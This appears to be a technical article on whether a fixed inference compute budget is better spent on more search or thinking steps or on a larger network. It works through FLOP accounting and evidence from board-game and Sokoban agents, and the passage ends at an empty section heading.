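# More test-time compute or a larger network at equal inference cost: the evidence from trained agents

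## What it means to match inference compute

In machine learning, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Examples include a chess program, the controller of a robot arm, and a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages. Most agents today choose actions with a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters, and the agent then uses the network repeatedly to make decisions.

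Trained agents rely mainly on two kinds of function. A policy maps what the agent observes to a choice of action, usually by giving a probability for each possible action. A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation onwards, for example as the chance of winning from a chess position or the reward a robot can still expect to collect. Some agents have a separate network for each function, and others have one network with two outputs. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and in the simplest case a decision takes one forward pass of the policy.

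Test-time compute is the computation that a trained system uses, beyond one pass through its network, to produce a decision or answer. A chess program can run its network on thousands of positions before it moves, and a language model can write ten answers and submit the best one. The same computation could have gone into a larger network that runs once. A designer with a fixed amount of computation per decision therefore has to choose between one large pass, many small ones, or something in between. Comparing these options fairly requires a rule for what counts as the same amount of computation. The usual rule is to count inference FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that the trained system uses to produce one decision or answer. A comparison is inference-matched when both options use the same number.

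### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication of two decimal numbers. In a plain layer of a network, each parameter multiplies one input and the product is added to a running sum, so each parameter takes two FLOPs. A forward pass through a network with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOPs. A language model uses that many for every token (a word or a piece of one) it reads or writes. A model with 3 billion parameters that reads 128 tokens and writes 64 uses 2 × 3 billion × 192, or about 1.2 trillion FLOPs. *AgentTTS* (2025), which deals with dividing test-time compute among the parts of a complex task, uses this amount as its unit of budget and converts samples from a large model into samples from a small one by their FLOPs. At equal lengths, one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes as many FLOPs as about 23 answers from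 the 3-billion-parameter model.

Training takes more compute per token than inference because the forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations. A training step therefore takes roughly 6N FLOPs per token, compared with 2N for a forward pass alone, where N is the number of parameters. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses both figures as the standard convention for language models. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) applies the same arithmetic to agents that learn from trial and error, which must also run their networks to collect experience. In its experiments on the video game Dota 2, each interaction with the game took one forward pass to act, then a forward and a backward pass to learn, for a total of 8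 FLOPs per parameter.

The 2N rule assumes that a forward pass uses each parameter once, so it underestimates the compute of networks that reuse parameters. Convolutional layers, common in agents that see images, apply the same parameters at every position, so their FLOPs per parameter are 2 times the height times the width of the layer's output. Hilton and colleagues saw this effect in agents for a set of simple video games. The final dense layer held between 16% and 90% of the parameters in some of their networks but at most 2% of the FLOPs. When they plotted the best network size against training compute, the results for wider and deeper networks agreed much better when they measured size in FLOPs per pass than in parameters. For networks that reuse parameters, "model size" is best read as the number of FLOPs in one forward pass.

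Attention, the operation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones, is a second complication for language models. The compute it takes per token grows with the length of the text, and 2N does not include this growth. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) accounts for it by giving every request a linear token term and a quadratic attention term. For a model with 1.14 billion parameters, Schwethelm and colleagues count 3.13 billion FLOPs per generated token with 4,000 tokens of context and 5.26 billion with 16,000, while 2N gives 2.27 billion in both cases. A long chain of reasoning therefore takes more compute than several short answers with the same total number of tokens.

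The compute total should include passes spent on rejected candidates and unsolved puzzles, since the agent cannot know in advance which passes it will waste. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) includes them and multiplies the number of network passes by the FLOPs per pass. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) counts passes instead of FLOPs. This works for one fixed model with outputs of similar length, because passes and FLOPs are then proportional, but it can mislead when the comparison includes networks of different sizes or when the program that scores the candidates is itself a large network. The unit also matters, because some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which halves every figure.

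### Ways to spend test-time compute

- Search: the agent uses its network to look ahead through possible moves and their consequences before it commits to one.
- Repeated layers: the network sends its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output.
- Parallel samples with a verifier: the agent draws several candidate answers or actions, and a scoring model or program, the verifier, picks one.
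- Longer reasoning: a language model writes more intermediate text before it gives its answer.
- Adaptation steps: the agent adjusts to the new task at the moment of use, either by updating its parameters or by making another trial and keeping the result in memory.

Test-time methods differ in how much compute they add. Search uses about one network query per position examined, according to the research group Epoch AI's 2023 work on trading training compute for inference compute. Repeating m of a network's L layers multiplies the compute for a pass by (L + m)/L, so a 32-layer model that runs 8 of its layers twice uses 1.25 times as much compute for every token. Parallel sampling, or best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates, takes one full answer per candidate plus the verifier's compute. Longer reasoning takes one pass per extra token. An adaptation step that updates the parameters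 is a small amount of training, and it uses about as much compute as three forward passes for each token or observation it learns from.

### Splitting a fixed budget

P(N, K) is the performance of an agent whose network uses N units of compute per pass and runs K times per decision. N now stands for compute instead of parameters, but for a plain network the two differ only by a factor of 2, which doesn't matter here. The compute budget per decision is fixed at C, so N × K = C. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives the same constraint for language models as K = C/(2N), with N in parameters, so halving the model allows twice as many samples.

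Suppose that at some split a slightly larger network would gain more than proportionally more passes. Then it pays to make the network 1% larger and cut the passes by 1%. The product stays the same and performance rises. The argument runs the other way if extra passes gain more. The only split that neither change can improve is the one where a proportional increase in N and the same proportional increase in K gain equally:

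∂P/∂(log N) = ∂P/∂(log K).

Put loosely, the best split is where a doubling of the network and a doubling of the passes are worth the same.

This invented example has a budget of 64 units of inference compute. Points measure performance relative to a single pass of a network that uses 1 unit per pass, and the contributions of network size and number of passes add together.

| Network cost N | Passes K | Points from N | Points from K | Total | Next doubling of N adds | Next doubling of K adds |
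|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 29 | 29 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 | 29 | 49 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 28 | 64 | 12 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 48 | 26 | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 56 | 22 | 78 | 4 | 4 |
| 32 | 2 | 60 | 14 | 74 | 2 | 8 |
| 64 | 1 | 62 | 0 | 62 | 1 | 14 |

The best split, a network of cost 16 that runs 4 times, is in the row where the last two columns agree. Moving to a network of cost 8 that runs 8 times gains 4 points from the extra passes but loses 8 from the smaller size. Moving to a network of cost 32 that runs twice gains 4 points from the larger size but loses 8 from having fewer passes.

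Both columns of points flatten out as each resource saturates, meaning that a further doubling adds little or nothing. In this example, passes saturate at about 16 and the network at about 64. Passes can saturate because the verifier no longer picks out the best candidate, or because the agent has already found the best move its network can recognise. A larger network can saturate because the task has a ceiling, or because the network had too little training to use its extra capacity. Saturation is also why the best split lies between the extremes. Each extreme puts the whole budget into one resource, well past its saturation point, and misses the first doublings of the other, which are more valuable.

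The number of extra passes needed to match the gain from a larger network changes from row to row for the same reason. At 16 × 4, doubling the passes improves performance as much as doubling the network. At 8 × 8, no number of extra passes can match doubling the network, because doubling the network adds 8 points and all further passes together add 3.

The best choice also depends on the budget. With 4 units and the same curves, it is one pass of a network of cost 4 (36 points, against 34 for 2 × 2). With 256 units, it is 32 × 8. A result at one budget, whether it favors the larger network or more passes, may therefore not hold at the next budget up.

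Hilton and colleagues prove the same condition for training, where the fixed product is model size N times the number E of interactions with the environment. In their fitted law, performance improves as the sum (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E shrinks, with N_c, E_c and the exponents as constants. The smallest product N × E that reaches a given performance satisfies α_N(N_c/N)^α_N = α_E(E_c/E)^α_E. At that point, a small percentage increase in N reduces the sum by as much as the same percentage increase in E.

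They also consider the case where every interaction needs extra compute to run the environment, and the same algebra applies at test time. If each pass needs a fixed amount of compute V for a verifier or a simulator, total compute is (N + V) × K, and at the best split the gain from doubling N, times (1 + V/N), equals the gain from doubling K. When the verifier uses as much compute as the network, the last doubling of passes must improve performance twice as much as the last doubling of size. The best split therefore shifts towards fewer passes of a larger network.

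The effects of network size and number of passes rarely just add. In Epoch AI's model of code generation, for example, larger models gain more from each extra sample. The equal-gain rule still holds in such cases, but one can no longer read the two gains from separate curves. The rule also assumes diminishing returns. Epoch AI fitted S-shaped curves to board-game agents, and returns increase on the lower part of such a curve. A split with equal gains there can be the worst one instead of the best, so the extreme splits are worth checking too.

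*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) runs a rough version of this test on real data. It estimates how much accuracy a repeated block of layers must add to justify using 1.29 times as much compute per token. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 7.9 points above the 4-billion-parameter model, with 2.25 times the parameters. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, using 1.29 times as much compute for a larger model would add (log 1.29/log 2.25) × 7.9, or about 2.5 points. Repeating layers in the 4-billion model changed its accuracy by 0.0 ± 1.1 points, so a larger model was the better use of compute in this case. Sukthanker and Cameron call the 2.5-point figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it can't be more than that because the slope is based on only two model sizes.

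### Four conventions for a fair match

Equal inference FLOPs is one of several conventions for matching inference compute, and the choice of convention can reverse the result. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) show this with a single family of models in *Scale or Reason?*. They trained two versions of language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the outputs of one larger teacher model. One version learned to answer directly, and the other learned to write out its reasoning first. The reasoning version is a clean example of extra test-time compute, though its training data were also longer.

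With equal parameters, reasoning won 28 of 40 pairings. On open-ended mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 55.4%, beating the 14-billion-parameter direct model at 53.6%. Matching parameters favours test-time compute because it doesn't count the extra passes. It can also hide large differences in compute. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) lists four versions of one image model that have 86 to 95 million parameters but use from 0.93 to 78.5 billion FLOPs per image, only because some cut the picture into smaller patches and so process more of them. Matching parameters makes sense when memory is the limit, as on a phone.

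At equal inference FLOPs, most of the advantage of reasoning disappeared. The reasoning models wrote 7 to 15 times as much text, and a 3-billion-parameter model that writes seven times as many tokens uses about as much compute as a 21-billion-parameter model that answers directly. On multiple-choice questions about code, a 7-billion-parameter direct model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with a tenth of the inference compute. Reasoning remained competitive on open-ended tasks from 7 billion parameters upwards. Matching inference compute favours the larger network in one respect, because it leaves out the compute used for training. It can also disadvantage whichever side has to shrink. Dehghani and colleagues point to a compute-matched comparison that cut the baseline to 20 million parameters, against 425 million for the proposed method. To avoid a weak baseline, Sukthanker and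 Cameron compare the model with repeated layers to the best of several ways to use the same FLOPs without repeating layers, including writing longer answers.

Matching training plus inference FLOPs also counts the compute used to train the larger network. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, for instance, combines a pretraining budget with the inference budget. Boizard and colleagues tallied training separately and found that it also counted against reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter direct model needed a fifth of the training compute of the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model for similar accuracy. Training's share of a combined total depends on how many decisions the system will make. In an example from Epoch AI, 300 million users each ask one question of 1,000 tokens a day. A year of that takes 110 trillion forward passes, which use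 about ten times the compute needed to train a model the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of 2020). With 3 million users, training takes ten times as much compute as use. The combined match therefore favours a small network with many passes when decisions are few, and it approaches the inference-only match as their number grows.

Buyers care about equal price, time or energy, but these are the hardest to pin down because they depend on hardware and load. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which cost fell 2.6-fold as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models how a provider can sell the same language model at a low price with slow output or at a higher price with fast output. Matching time favours work that can run in parallel, such as independent samples, over sequential work, such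 as long reasoning or repeated layers. In an experiment by Dehghani and colleagues, a 48-layer image model clearly beat a shallower, wider one with about the same FLOPs and parameters, but the advantage was no longer clear when the two were compared by milliseconds per image.

### Why equal FLOPs can differ in delay and memory

A chip spends part of its time on arithmetic and part on fetching numbers from memory, and FLOPs measure only the arithmetic. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a language model reads a prompt all at once, in large matrix multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy. But it writes one token at a time, and the chip loads all the weights for each token and uses them once, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) attributes the cost of writing to moving data. Two systems with equal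 FLOPs can therefore differ greatly in delay if one reads a long document and the other writes a long argument.

Parallel sampling reduces the problem because one load of the weights serves every sample in the batch. But each sample has its own key-value cache, the store of intermediate results for every token so far, and the chip must read that too. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) estimates that these reads come to account for most of the delay as texts get longer and batches larger. Sequential work can't share loads of the weights in this way. *SweetSpot* (2026), a model of the energy efficiency of inference, notes that generating the output often takes up most of the total time when outputs are long, because each token has to wait for the one before.

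Measured inference times can favour the larger network more than FLOPs do. On one Nvidia H100 processor, Sukthanker and Cameron found that repeating layers in a small model made each token take 1.2 to 1.3 times as long, about as expected from the number of layers. An ordinary model with five times the parameters took only 1.4 times as long per token as the small model with repeated layers and was far more accurate (83% against 48%), though it needed about five times the memory.

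Memory has to be compared separately from FLOPs. Schwethelm and colleagues compared a 20-layer model with a version that runs a shared two-layer block eight times, keeping the total number of layer passes at 20. FLOPs per token stayed within 5% and the weights shrank from 2.55 to 0.98 gigabytes. Yet the number of 4,000-token texts that an 80-gigabyte processor could hold at once rose only from 105 to 108, because the caches take up nearly all the space and did not shrink. When they kept the parameters equal and let the number of layer passes grow 6.6-fold, the caches grew with it and the processor could hold only 16. This capacity limits how many candidates an agent can generate in parallel.

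## Board games: more search or a larger network

Computer scientists first had to choose between examining more positions and judging each one better when they wrote programs to play board games. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined over 100 million positions per second. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go in 2016 while examining orders of magnitude fewer positions, because one neural network suggested promising moves and another judged the positions they led to. A year later, AlphaGo Zero used one network for both jobs and learned only by playing against itself. It was competent without search but far stronger with it. AlphaZero then applied the method to Go, chess and shogi, and most experiments on search and network size use its algorithm.

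### How the program chooses a move

An AlphaZero-style program uses its network's policy and value outputs to build a tree of possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts with the current position and grows by about one position per search step:

1. The program follows moves down the tree from the current position. At each position it takes the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average value found so far behind that move, and a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
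2. When it arrives at a position outside the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once, which gives new move probabilities and a value.
3. It carries the value back up the path and updates the averages and visit counts, reversing the sign at every turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

When the steps run out, the program usually plays the move it visited most. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, writes the bonus as

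U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √max(1, N(s)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where P(s, a) is the policy's probability for move a in position s, N(s) and N(s, a) count the visits to the position and to the move, and c is a constant (1.5 in Braun's training runs). Suppose the policy favours a move that wins a pawn. If the search finds a dangerous reply, the move's average value falls and later steps go to safer moves. The same search also supplies the training data: the network learns to predict the visit counts and the final result.

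Each search step takes one forward pass unless it reaches a finished game, so K in the budget N × K is the number of search steps. Researchers also call a search step a node, a visit or a simulation. The program knows the rules, so it can compute the position after any move exactly, whereas a robot that plans ahead often needs a learned model of its surroundings. Caching network outputs barely reduces the number of forward passes. In Braun's chess program, a cache shared within each process held the needed position less than 1% of the time. FLOPs leave out the work of handling the tree, which usually runs on the CPU.

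### What an Elo difference means

Most of these experiments measure strength in Elo points. If player i has rating r_i and player j has r_j, the expected score of i is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)),

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, use the fact that Elo is a logarithmic scale. If every tenfold increase in a resource adds c points, playing strength is proportional to the resource raised to the power α = c/400. Doubling the resource then adds about 120α points, and the player with twice as much has an expected score of 2^α/(1 + 2^α) against an opponent with the original amount. If α = 1, doubling the resource adds about 120 points and gives an expected score of two thirds.

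Gains per doubling of compute must eventually shrink, because no player can do better than perfect play. Near that limit, more search and a larger network both add little strength, so comparing them is of little use to a designer. Agents reach the limit sooner in small games. Elo also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin, which isn't true of every game.

### Hex: training compute in exchange for search

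*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training compute and search substitute for each other in Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with networks from one layer of one unit to eight layers of 1,024 units, and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games. Jones set zero Elo at the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and the best trained agents matched MoHex.

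With a 64-step search, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best achievable strength by about 500 Elo points. That is 150 points per doubling, which gives the player with twice the compute a score of about 70%. Jones rounds this to two thirds and notes that the odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. The gains stop at perfect play, and the compute needed to reach it grew about sevenfold with each step up in board size.

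Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9 × 9 board and varied the search at test time from 1 step to 512. Each snapshot's strength followed an S-shaped curve against search size. At equal strength, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times the test-time compute, until the search was down to a single step. Together with the 500 points gained per tenfold increase in training, this implies that doubling test-time compute adds very roughly 130 points where the curves are steep. The even exchange surprised Jones, who had expected a given gain in strength to need much less compute at test time than in training. He suggests that the exchange is so even because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

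Jones increased training compute by using deeper networks, wider networks and longer training runs. A longer run improves the network without adding compute to each search step, whereas a larger network needs more compute at every step. The 10-for-15 rate mixes the two. A designer can use it to estimate how much search extra training can save, an exchange that researchers have since measured for language models too, but not to decide whether a fixed compute budget per move should go to a larger network or to more search steps.

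### Connect Four at equal inference compute

Neumann and Gros directly compared more search with a larger network in an appendix to their study of Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to line up pieces. Their main experiments fixed search at 300 steps per move, in training and in play, and varied the width of the hidden layers in fully connected networks from 4 to 256 units, with six random seeds per training setup. In both games, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The ratio of two agents' expected scores scaled as the ratio of their parameter counts raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so a Connect Four network with twice the parameters gained about 106 Elo points and scored 65% against the smaller one. Elo levelled off only where agents came within 10 points of a program that plays Connect Four perfectly.

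Those 106 points are too high an estimate of the advantage of a larger network, because with the search fixed at 300 steps, a network twice the size also uses twice the compute per move. To correct for this, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents the same compute budget per move and reduced the number of search steps in proportion to the compute each forward pass used. The smallest networks then searched for up to about a hundred times as many steps as the largest. They repeated this for several budgets and left out any agent whose budget allowed fewer than two steps.

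Larger networks were still stronger over much of the range. At every budget, Elo rose steadily with size among the smaller networks. The largest networks fell below this trend, and the drop began at larger sizes when the budget was bigger. At the largest budgets, Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of network size for all but the largest networks. Neumann and Gros describe the exponent there as significantly smaller than at 300 steps. The equal-gain rule predicts this, since doubling the network's size now halves its search.

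Perfect play can't fully explain the drop. A bigger budget makes every agent stronger, so if perfect play were the only cause, the trend would have stopped at smaller networks as the budget grew. It stopped at larger ones instead. More likely, the largest networks had too little of the budget left for search. A two-step search can look at no more than two of the seven moves available in Connect Four, so it adds almost nothing to the network's first choice.

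The experiment has the right design for the question, but it covers one small game that a computer can solve completely. It also matches only inference compute. The larger networks used more training compute because all agents trained for the same number of steps. When Neumann and Gros instead held training compute equal across networks, the best network size grew roughly as that compute to the power 0.6. If that rule held for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been stronger with networks up to 100 times larger at the same training compute. Neumann and Gros add that a small network can still be the right choice when each move has a time limit.

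A larger network can also play worse even when it gets as many search steps as a smaller one, and so uses more compute. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents for checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, again with 300 search steps for every network size. Elo rose with size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents with other training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play doesn't explain the decline. Pieces gradually leave the board in both games, so a few nearly empty positions recur often in the training data. In Oware, the larger networks fitted these easy endings better and the openings worse. The largest one first improved on early positions and later got worse at them. Neumann and Gros think it forgot them as training went on, but this is a hypothesis, and there is less evidence for checkers.

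### Chess: what a doubling of search adds

Braun trained a chess network of 6.32 million parameters from scratch in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. To measure the effect of search, he kept the network and its opponent fixed and varied only the number of search steps. The network's score rose from 0.318 at 200 steps to 0.537 at 400 and 0.748 at 1,600. Braun's fit to the middle and upper part of this range gives about 81 Elo per doubling of steps, so the player with twice the search would score about 0.61.

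The gain shrinks at larger budgets. Braun rated the final network against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, limited to a fixed number of positions per move:

| Search steps per move | Elo | Gain per doubling since the row above | Score for the side with twice the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (policy only) | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 120 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 | 58% |
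| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 | 56% |

The last two columns are approximate values calculated from Braun's ratings with the Elo formula. Each rating is based on 100 games, and at 1,000 steps the ratings measured against two opponents differed by 102 points. Braun also evaluated more positions in parallel at the larger budgets, which weakens the search slightly. Still, the drop from over 100 points per doubling to about 41 is too large for these effects to explain easily.

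Parallel evaluation matters when cost is measured in seconds. Search is sequential, because the result of one step guides the next. If the program sends 16 positions to the network together, it chooses most of them without the others' results. At 1,000 steps, this batching made Braun's matches about eleven times faster and lowered the rating by 45 points, which is within the matches' margin of error. At 100 steps, it lowered the rating by about 235 points.

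Alsakka (2026), in *Efficient Thinking*, found a steadier return from search. His chess network has 3.45 million parameters and learned from positions scored by Stockfish. Eight hundred search steps made it 286 rating points stronger than it was without search. Each further doubling, up to 12,800 steps, added about 55 points (a 58% score), with no sign of flattening. Networks 1.4 to 2 times larger brought no measurable gain.

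At face value, these results favour search, since doubling the steps adds 55 points and doubling the network adds nothing. But Alsakka's rating scale is coarse, with errors of 76 to 115 points on each searched rating. The ratings once failed to show a difference of about 200 points between two search methods, which he found only by playing them directly against each other. An apparent gain of 60 points for a larger network also disappeared in a more careful rematch. The network may also have had too little training data to use extra parameters, since eight times more positions improved play by about 90 points.

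### Small and large chess networks at equal compute

Braun also compared networks of different sizes under matched budgets. He trained small "student" networks to imitate a larger "teacher", using either the teacher's own predictions or the search results stored from its training games. He then gave the student more search steps to make up for its size:

| Student | Steps, student against teacher | What the match holds equal | Student's Elo relative to teacher |
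|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 million parameters | 25 against 25 | search steps | −176 |
| 1.33 million parameters | 58 against 25 | measured compute | −38 |
| 0.47 million parameters | 64 against 64 | search steps | −291 |
| 0.47 million parameters | 186 against 64 | measured speed | −166 |
| 0.47 million parameters | 850 against 64 | network arithmetic | about 0 |

The 0.47-million-parameter student is 13.2 times smaller than its teacher, so at equal inference FLOPs it can run about 13 times as many search steps. With that many steps, the two played level. In equal time, however, the student ran only 2.9 times as many steps, because handling the tree and running the network carry overheads that don't shrink with the network. Under that comparison the teacher was 166 points ahead, an expected score of 72%.

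Braun's speed measurements show that the amount of arithmetic in a network only loosely predicts its running time. In one family of networks, a version with 120 channels per layer needed less arithmetic than a version with 128 but processed about 10% fewer positions per second. Based on its arithmetic, a version with 136 channels should have run at 89% of the speed of the 128-channel one, but it ran at 58%. The ranking of deep and shallow designs also changed with the number of positions the chip processed at once.

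The two network sizes may tie at equal arithmetic only when budgets are small. Braun later trained another student, with 0.47 million parameters, on data from the final network's run. Against the same Stockfish opponent, this student reached 2,697 Elo with 10,000 steps, while the final network, with 6.32 million parameters, reached 2,823 with 1,000. If arithmetic is proportional to parameters, the larger network used about a third more, which is worth about 34 points at 81 points per doubling, so it was still roughly 90 points ahead. The first comparison, with the teacher at 64 steps, was level. In the experiments with equal steps, the teacher's lead over the 1.33-million-parameter student also grew with more steps, from 176 points at 25 steps to 258 at 250. Both results agree with the Connect Four finding that a bigger budget per move supports a larger network.

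The students learned by imitation rather than self-play, and a small network trained through its own self-play might do better. Braun ran most of the component experiments with a single random seed. He also warns that the teacher of the 1.33-million-parameter student had a known weakness in converting won games, so those gaps may not carry over to his final network.

The evidence from Go is less direct. *Extra Networks*, a page from the open-source Go project KataGo, lists a heavily optimised network of six blocks of layers, posted in April 2025. According to its description, the network may match or beat many of the project's older ten-block networks at equal search steps while running much faster. Better training can thus make up for having fewer layers, and a comparison between an old large network and a new small one will favour the small one for reasons unrelated to size. According to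 the page, the network also has too few layers to take in the whole board at once, so it may misjudge large groups of stones and races to capture.

### Backgammon: strength against speed

Backgammon programs search differently because the dice make the tree very wide. They usually look ahead a fixed number of turns and average over all 21 distinct rolls. Without look-ahead, a program runs its network once on the position after each legal move and plays the move it rates best. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) trained networks of several sizes by self-play and measured their strength and speed in this setting, on one processor thread. Strength is the average amount won per game against the main network, in thousandths of the basic stake, for games with the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes.

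| Hidden layers | Parameters | Won per game against the main network | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103,000 | −158 | 28,300 |
| 2 | 366,000 | −25 | 8,580 |
| 3 | 497,000 | −5 | 6,390 |
| 4 (main network) | 563,000 | 0 | 5,650 |
| 5 | 629,000 | +5 | 5,060 |
| 5, two of them wider | 1,074,000 | +16 | 3,080 |

Adding layers helps much less as the network grows. Going from one layer to two gained about 77 units per doubling of time per decision, while going from the main network to the largest gained about 18 per doubling. The one- to three-layer networks trained on fixed schedules and hadn't converged, so the gains at small sizes are probably somewhat overstated.

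Strehl also played the main network, without look-ahead, against GNU Backgammon, an open-source program whose three networks have about 30,000 weights each. The larger network won 85 units per game when GNU Backgammon also used no look-ahead. One turn of look-ahead cut GNU Backgammon's loss to 27 units per game but made it about 29 times slower. The larger network took about 7 times as long as GNU Backgammon without look-ahead, so it was both stronger and almost 4 times faster than GNU Backgammon with one turn of look-ahead. With two turns, GNU Backgammon won 21 units per game but took about 75 times as long per decision as the larger network.

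These programs differ in more than network size. GNU Backgammon uses hand-designed input features, was trained differently and has highly optimised code. Strehl's code is not highly optimised, so the larger network's lead in speed is, if anything, understated. But the result concerns the smallest amounts of search. When Strehl had a stronger commercial program grade each decision, two turns of look-ahead cut GNU Backgammon's error rate from 2.21 to 0.51 and the larger network's from 0.80 to 0.29, which closed most of the gap.

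Much of the advantage of a larger network in backgammon comes from the amount of compute that the first turn of look-ahead requires. In chess a designer can add search steps one at a time, but in backgammon the smallest increase in depth multiplied GNU Backgammon's time per decision by 29, even though the program skipped unpromising moves. A network can grow by a small amount, such as 10%, so only a larger network fits within a compute budget that is too small for a full turn of look-ahead.

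## Sokoban: extra thinking steps or more layers

Chess and backgammon programs look ahead by applying the rules of the game. The main agents studied in Sokoban have no search procedure, so any looking ahead has to happen inside the network's layers. Sokoban is a single-player puzzle in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. One bad early push can make a level unsolvable, so computation is worth most before the first push.

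*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the levels that most later work uses. Each level is a 10 × 10 grid, including the outer wall, with four boxes. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from a generator. The "medium" ones are levels that a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the "hard" ones are levels that a stronger network also failed to solve.

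### A network that carries its state forward

Guez and colleagues built an agent called DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM layer stores a set of numbers for each square of the grid and updates them using the neighbouring squares. DRC(D, N) stacks D of these layers and runs the stack N times on each observation, so DRC(3,3) makes nine layer passes per move. Each run through the stack is called a tick. After the last tick the agent chooses a move. The stored numbers carry over to the next move, so each move builds on the computation from all earlier ones. The agent learned by trial and error, without a model of the game.

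Guez and colleagues also compared three networks that each make nine layer passes per move and so use about the same inference FLOPs. DRC(1,9), which repeats one layer nine times, did worse than the other two. DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once, learned more slowly at first than DRC(3,3), which runs three layers three times, but reached a similar level. When they trained on the harder medium levels instead, DRC(9,1) solved 94% after a billion steps of experience, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

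### What a thinking step adds

A thinking step is a time step in which the agent receives the same observation again and its action has no effect, but the network still updates its internal state. In DRC(3,3), each thinking step adds three ticks, or nine layer passes, and no parameters. Guez and colleagues inserted up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level, without retraining, and the agents solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped state did not improve.

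Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, for 2 billion steps. Six thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7%, but success dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. Doubling the training run from 1 to 2 billion steps raised the same architecture's success rate on these levels from 70.4% to 76.6%.

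How much the extra steps add to compute depends on whether the budget covers a move or a level. Six thinking steps before the first move multiply that move's compute by seven. Over a level that takes 30 moves, the median solution length in the unfiltered training set, they add only 20%. A network seven times larger would fit the same limit on the first move but would use seven times the compute on every later move.

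Levels with longer optimal solutions gained most from thinking steps. In levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them, which suggests that the extra computation prevents a greedy first push. The agent also sometimes gets extra computation by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every move carries a small penalty. Most of these detours start within the first five moves, and six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of those early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a detour with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the detour for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. Some of the benefit of thinking steps therefore comes from computation that the agent would otherwise have done during wasted moves.

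Extra thinking steps did not make up for a small network. DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move, also solved more levels with thinking steps, but the levels it gained were no longer than the ones it already solved, whereas DRC(3,3) gained longer ones. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller network has limited capacity to plan. A larger network was not enough on its own either. Their ResNet, a network of ordinary layers with 3.07 million parameters and no carried state, solved 59.4% of medium levels after 2 billion training steps, against 76.6% for DRC(3,3). Thinking steps can't help the ResNet because it always gives the same output for the same observation.

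Most of the benefit of extra thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After about 200 million, the benefit plateaued on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent had become better at deciding for itself when to pause.

### The plan inside the network

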